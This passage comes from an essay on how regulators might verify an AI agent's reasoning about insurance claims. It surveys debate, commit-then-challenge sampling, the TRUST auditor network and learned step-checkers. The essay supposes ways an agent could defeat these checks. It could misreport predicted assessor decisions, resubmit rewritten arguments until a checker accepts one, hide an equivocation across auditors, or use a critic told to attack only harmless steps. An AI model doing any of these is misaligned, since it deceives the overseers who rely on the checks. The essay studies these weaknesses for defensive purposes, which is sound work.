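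An honest agent wins if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is "stable". If each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, an argument is stable with parameter ρ when the chance that such errors change the conclusion is at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, the conclusion that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true has ρ = 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each could in the worst case make the conclusion certain to fail. The kitchen denial needs perhaps three facts, so its ρ is about 3.

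If the agent can't find a stable argument, it loses even when it is right. This is a safe way to fail if the danger is accepting a false claim, but an honest insurer might object to losing when it is right. The estimator's work also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The guarantee is an average over many questions. Training with these rewards favours correct answers, but it can still produce a wrong verdict on any one customer's claim. The theory is also still changing. An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which left an error in the main theorem, and three of the authors have since found and corrected it.

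### Committing to the answers people would give

Debate needs two models of similar ability, at least one of them truthful, and both conditions are hard to guarantee. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use an opposing model. This method is probably the closest existing work to a commit-then-challenge protocol for reasoning that depends on human judgement.

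The prover lists every question that its conclusion depends on and that only a person could answer, along with the answer it expects to each. It commits to this list in a Merkle tree, then gives a short cryptographic proof that the conclusion follows from those answers. The verifier picks a few entries at random, has the prover open them, and asks real people those questions.

Checking a random sample of answers works if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the answers is wrong. If the conclusion can withstand errors in up to 5 per cent of the answers, a false conclusion means more than 5 per cent are wrong, and a random sample of 60 will include at least one wrong answer about 95 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method can work for every argument of this kind. If one wrong answer is enough to reverse the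 conclusion, the verifier has to check nearly all the answers.

The kitchen denial may depend on a single judgement, such as whether the leak was gradual. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose the agent has to predict the decisions of 100 assessors, 70 of whom would pay the claim. To get a majority for denial, it must misreport at least 21 of them. A regulator who asked 12 assessors chosen at random would find at least one misreported decision about 95 per cent of the time. If most assessors misread the policy in the same way, the majority will be wrong even if the agent predicts it correctly.

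### Many auditors, or a trained one

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single judge with a network of auditors. It splits a piece of reasoning into parts at five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations, and sends simple parts to programs or language models and difficult ones to people. The auditors are the ones who commit. Each publishes a hash of its vote before anyone reveals theirs, so nobody can copy, and a blockchain records the votes. Each auditor sees only fragments, which makes it hard to reconstruct the operator's full reasoning.

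Huang and colleagues say that the system reaches correct results with up to 30 per cent of participants acting maliciously. In one worked example, they assume that programs never err, language models err 5 per cent of the time and honest people 30 per cent, and that one human auditor in ten is malicious. A single human vote is therefore correct 63 per cent of the time. If people's errors are independent, a majority of five would be right about 73 per cent of the time and a majority of 25 about 91 per cent. Twenty-five copies of one language model would be much less useful, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

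Splitting the reasoning between auditors can also hide the change in what "excluded damage" means. One auditor could approve the first premise in the sense that makes it true, while another approves the second premise in the other sense.

A regulator could instead train a model to check reasoning step by step. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many examples this takes. If the right checker is one of a million candidates, about 340 labelled arguments are enough to find, with 95 per cent confidence, a checker that is wrong on at most 5 per cent of similar arguments.

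Relying on arguments being similar to the training examples is a weakness, because an agent whose argument fails can rewrite it and try again, and the new versions may look nothing like those examples. If the checker wrongly accepted each rewrite 9.7 per cent of the time, as VeryTrace's did with faulty solutions, it would accept a faulty argument within ten attempts about 64 per cent of the time.

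Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of checker, which on most problems must reject every faulty argument. If each problem has only a few acceptable arguments and the checker learns from all of them, the number of examples needed still grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If there are many acceptable arguments and the checker sees just one for each problem, the examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, which here is a million.

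The follow-up paper, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), lets the agent adapt to the checker while the checker is still learning. A checker that must never accept a wrong step has to reject anything doubtful. In some of the paper's examples, letting the checker accept one wrong step prevents an arbitrarily large number of wrongful rejections. The paper treats wrongful rejections as the less harmful error because the agent can try again. That makes sense for a system that solves problems, but in an audit a wrongful rejection could get an honest insurer fined. The analysis also assumes that an expert could judge each step from the problem and the steps before it.

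### What the judge's verdict is worth

A cryptographic verifier can make its chance of error arbitrarily small by using larger numbers or asking more questions. But repeating a debate removes only the errors that vary from one run to the next. If judges find a certain bad argument persuasive, they will do so in all 130 debates. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves open whether debate can tolerate a judge who is reliably wrong about some questions.

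*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a way to test whether a customer would be better off with a debate than with one persuasive expert. A judge who hasn't read a story hears either two debaters or a single consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters can show the judge verified quotations. According to the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, experiments on debate, mostly with language models as both debaters and judges, have shown some positive signs on standard datasets. However, the questions in those datasets have known answers, and customers tend to dispute claims with no known answer.

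The critic is another weak point. If it is a copy of the agent, it may have learned the same bias from the same old claims, and so fail to question dating the leak from the damp smell. If the insurer runs both models, it can also train or instruct the critic to attack only harmless steps. The regulator should therefore supply the critic, preferably one from a different developer, although models trained on much the same text may still miss some of the same errors.

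Even a perfect judge and critic could determine only whether the argument is sound, not whether it produced the decision. Barnes and Christiano accept that an honest debater may have to defend a belief with an argument that differs from how it reached that belief, which is reasonable if the aim is a correct answer.

The regulator still needs the postcode test to find out whether the postcode mattered, but it could let the critic choose some of the claims and the new addresses. A critic given the agent's reasoning on thousands of claims might find a revealing pair much sooner than random selection would.
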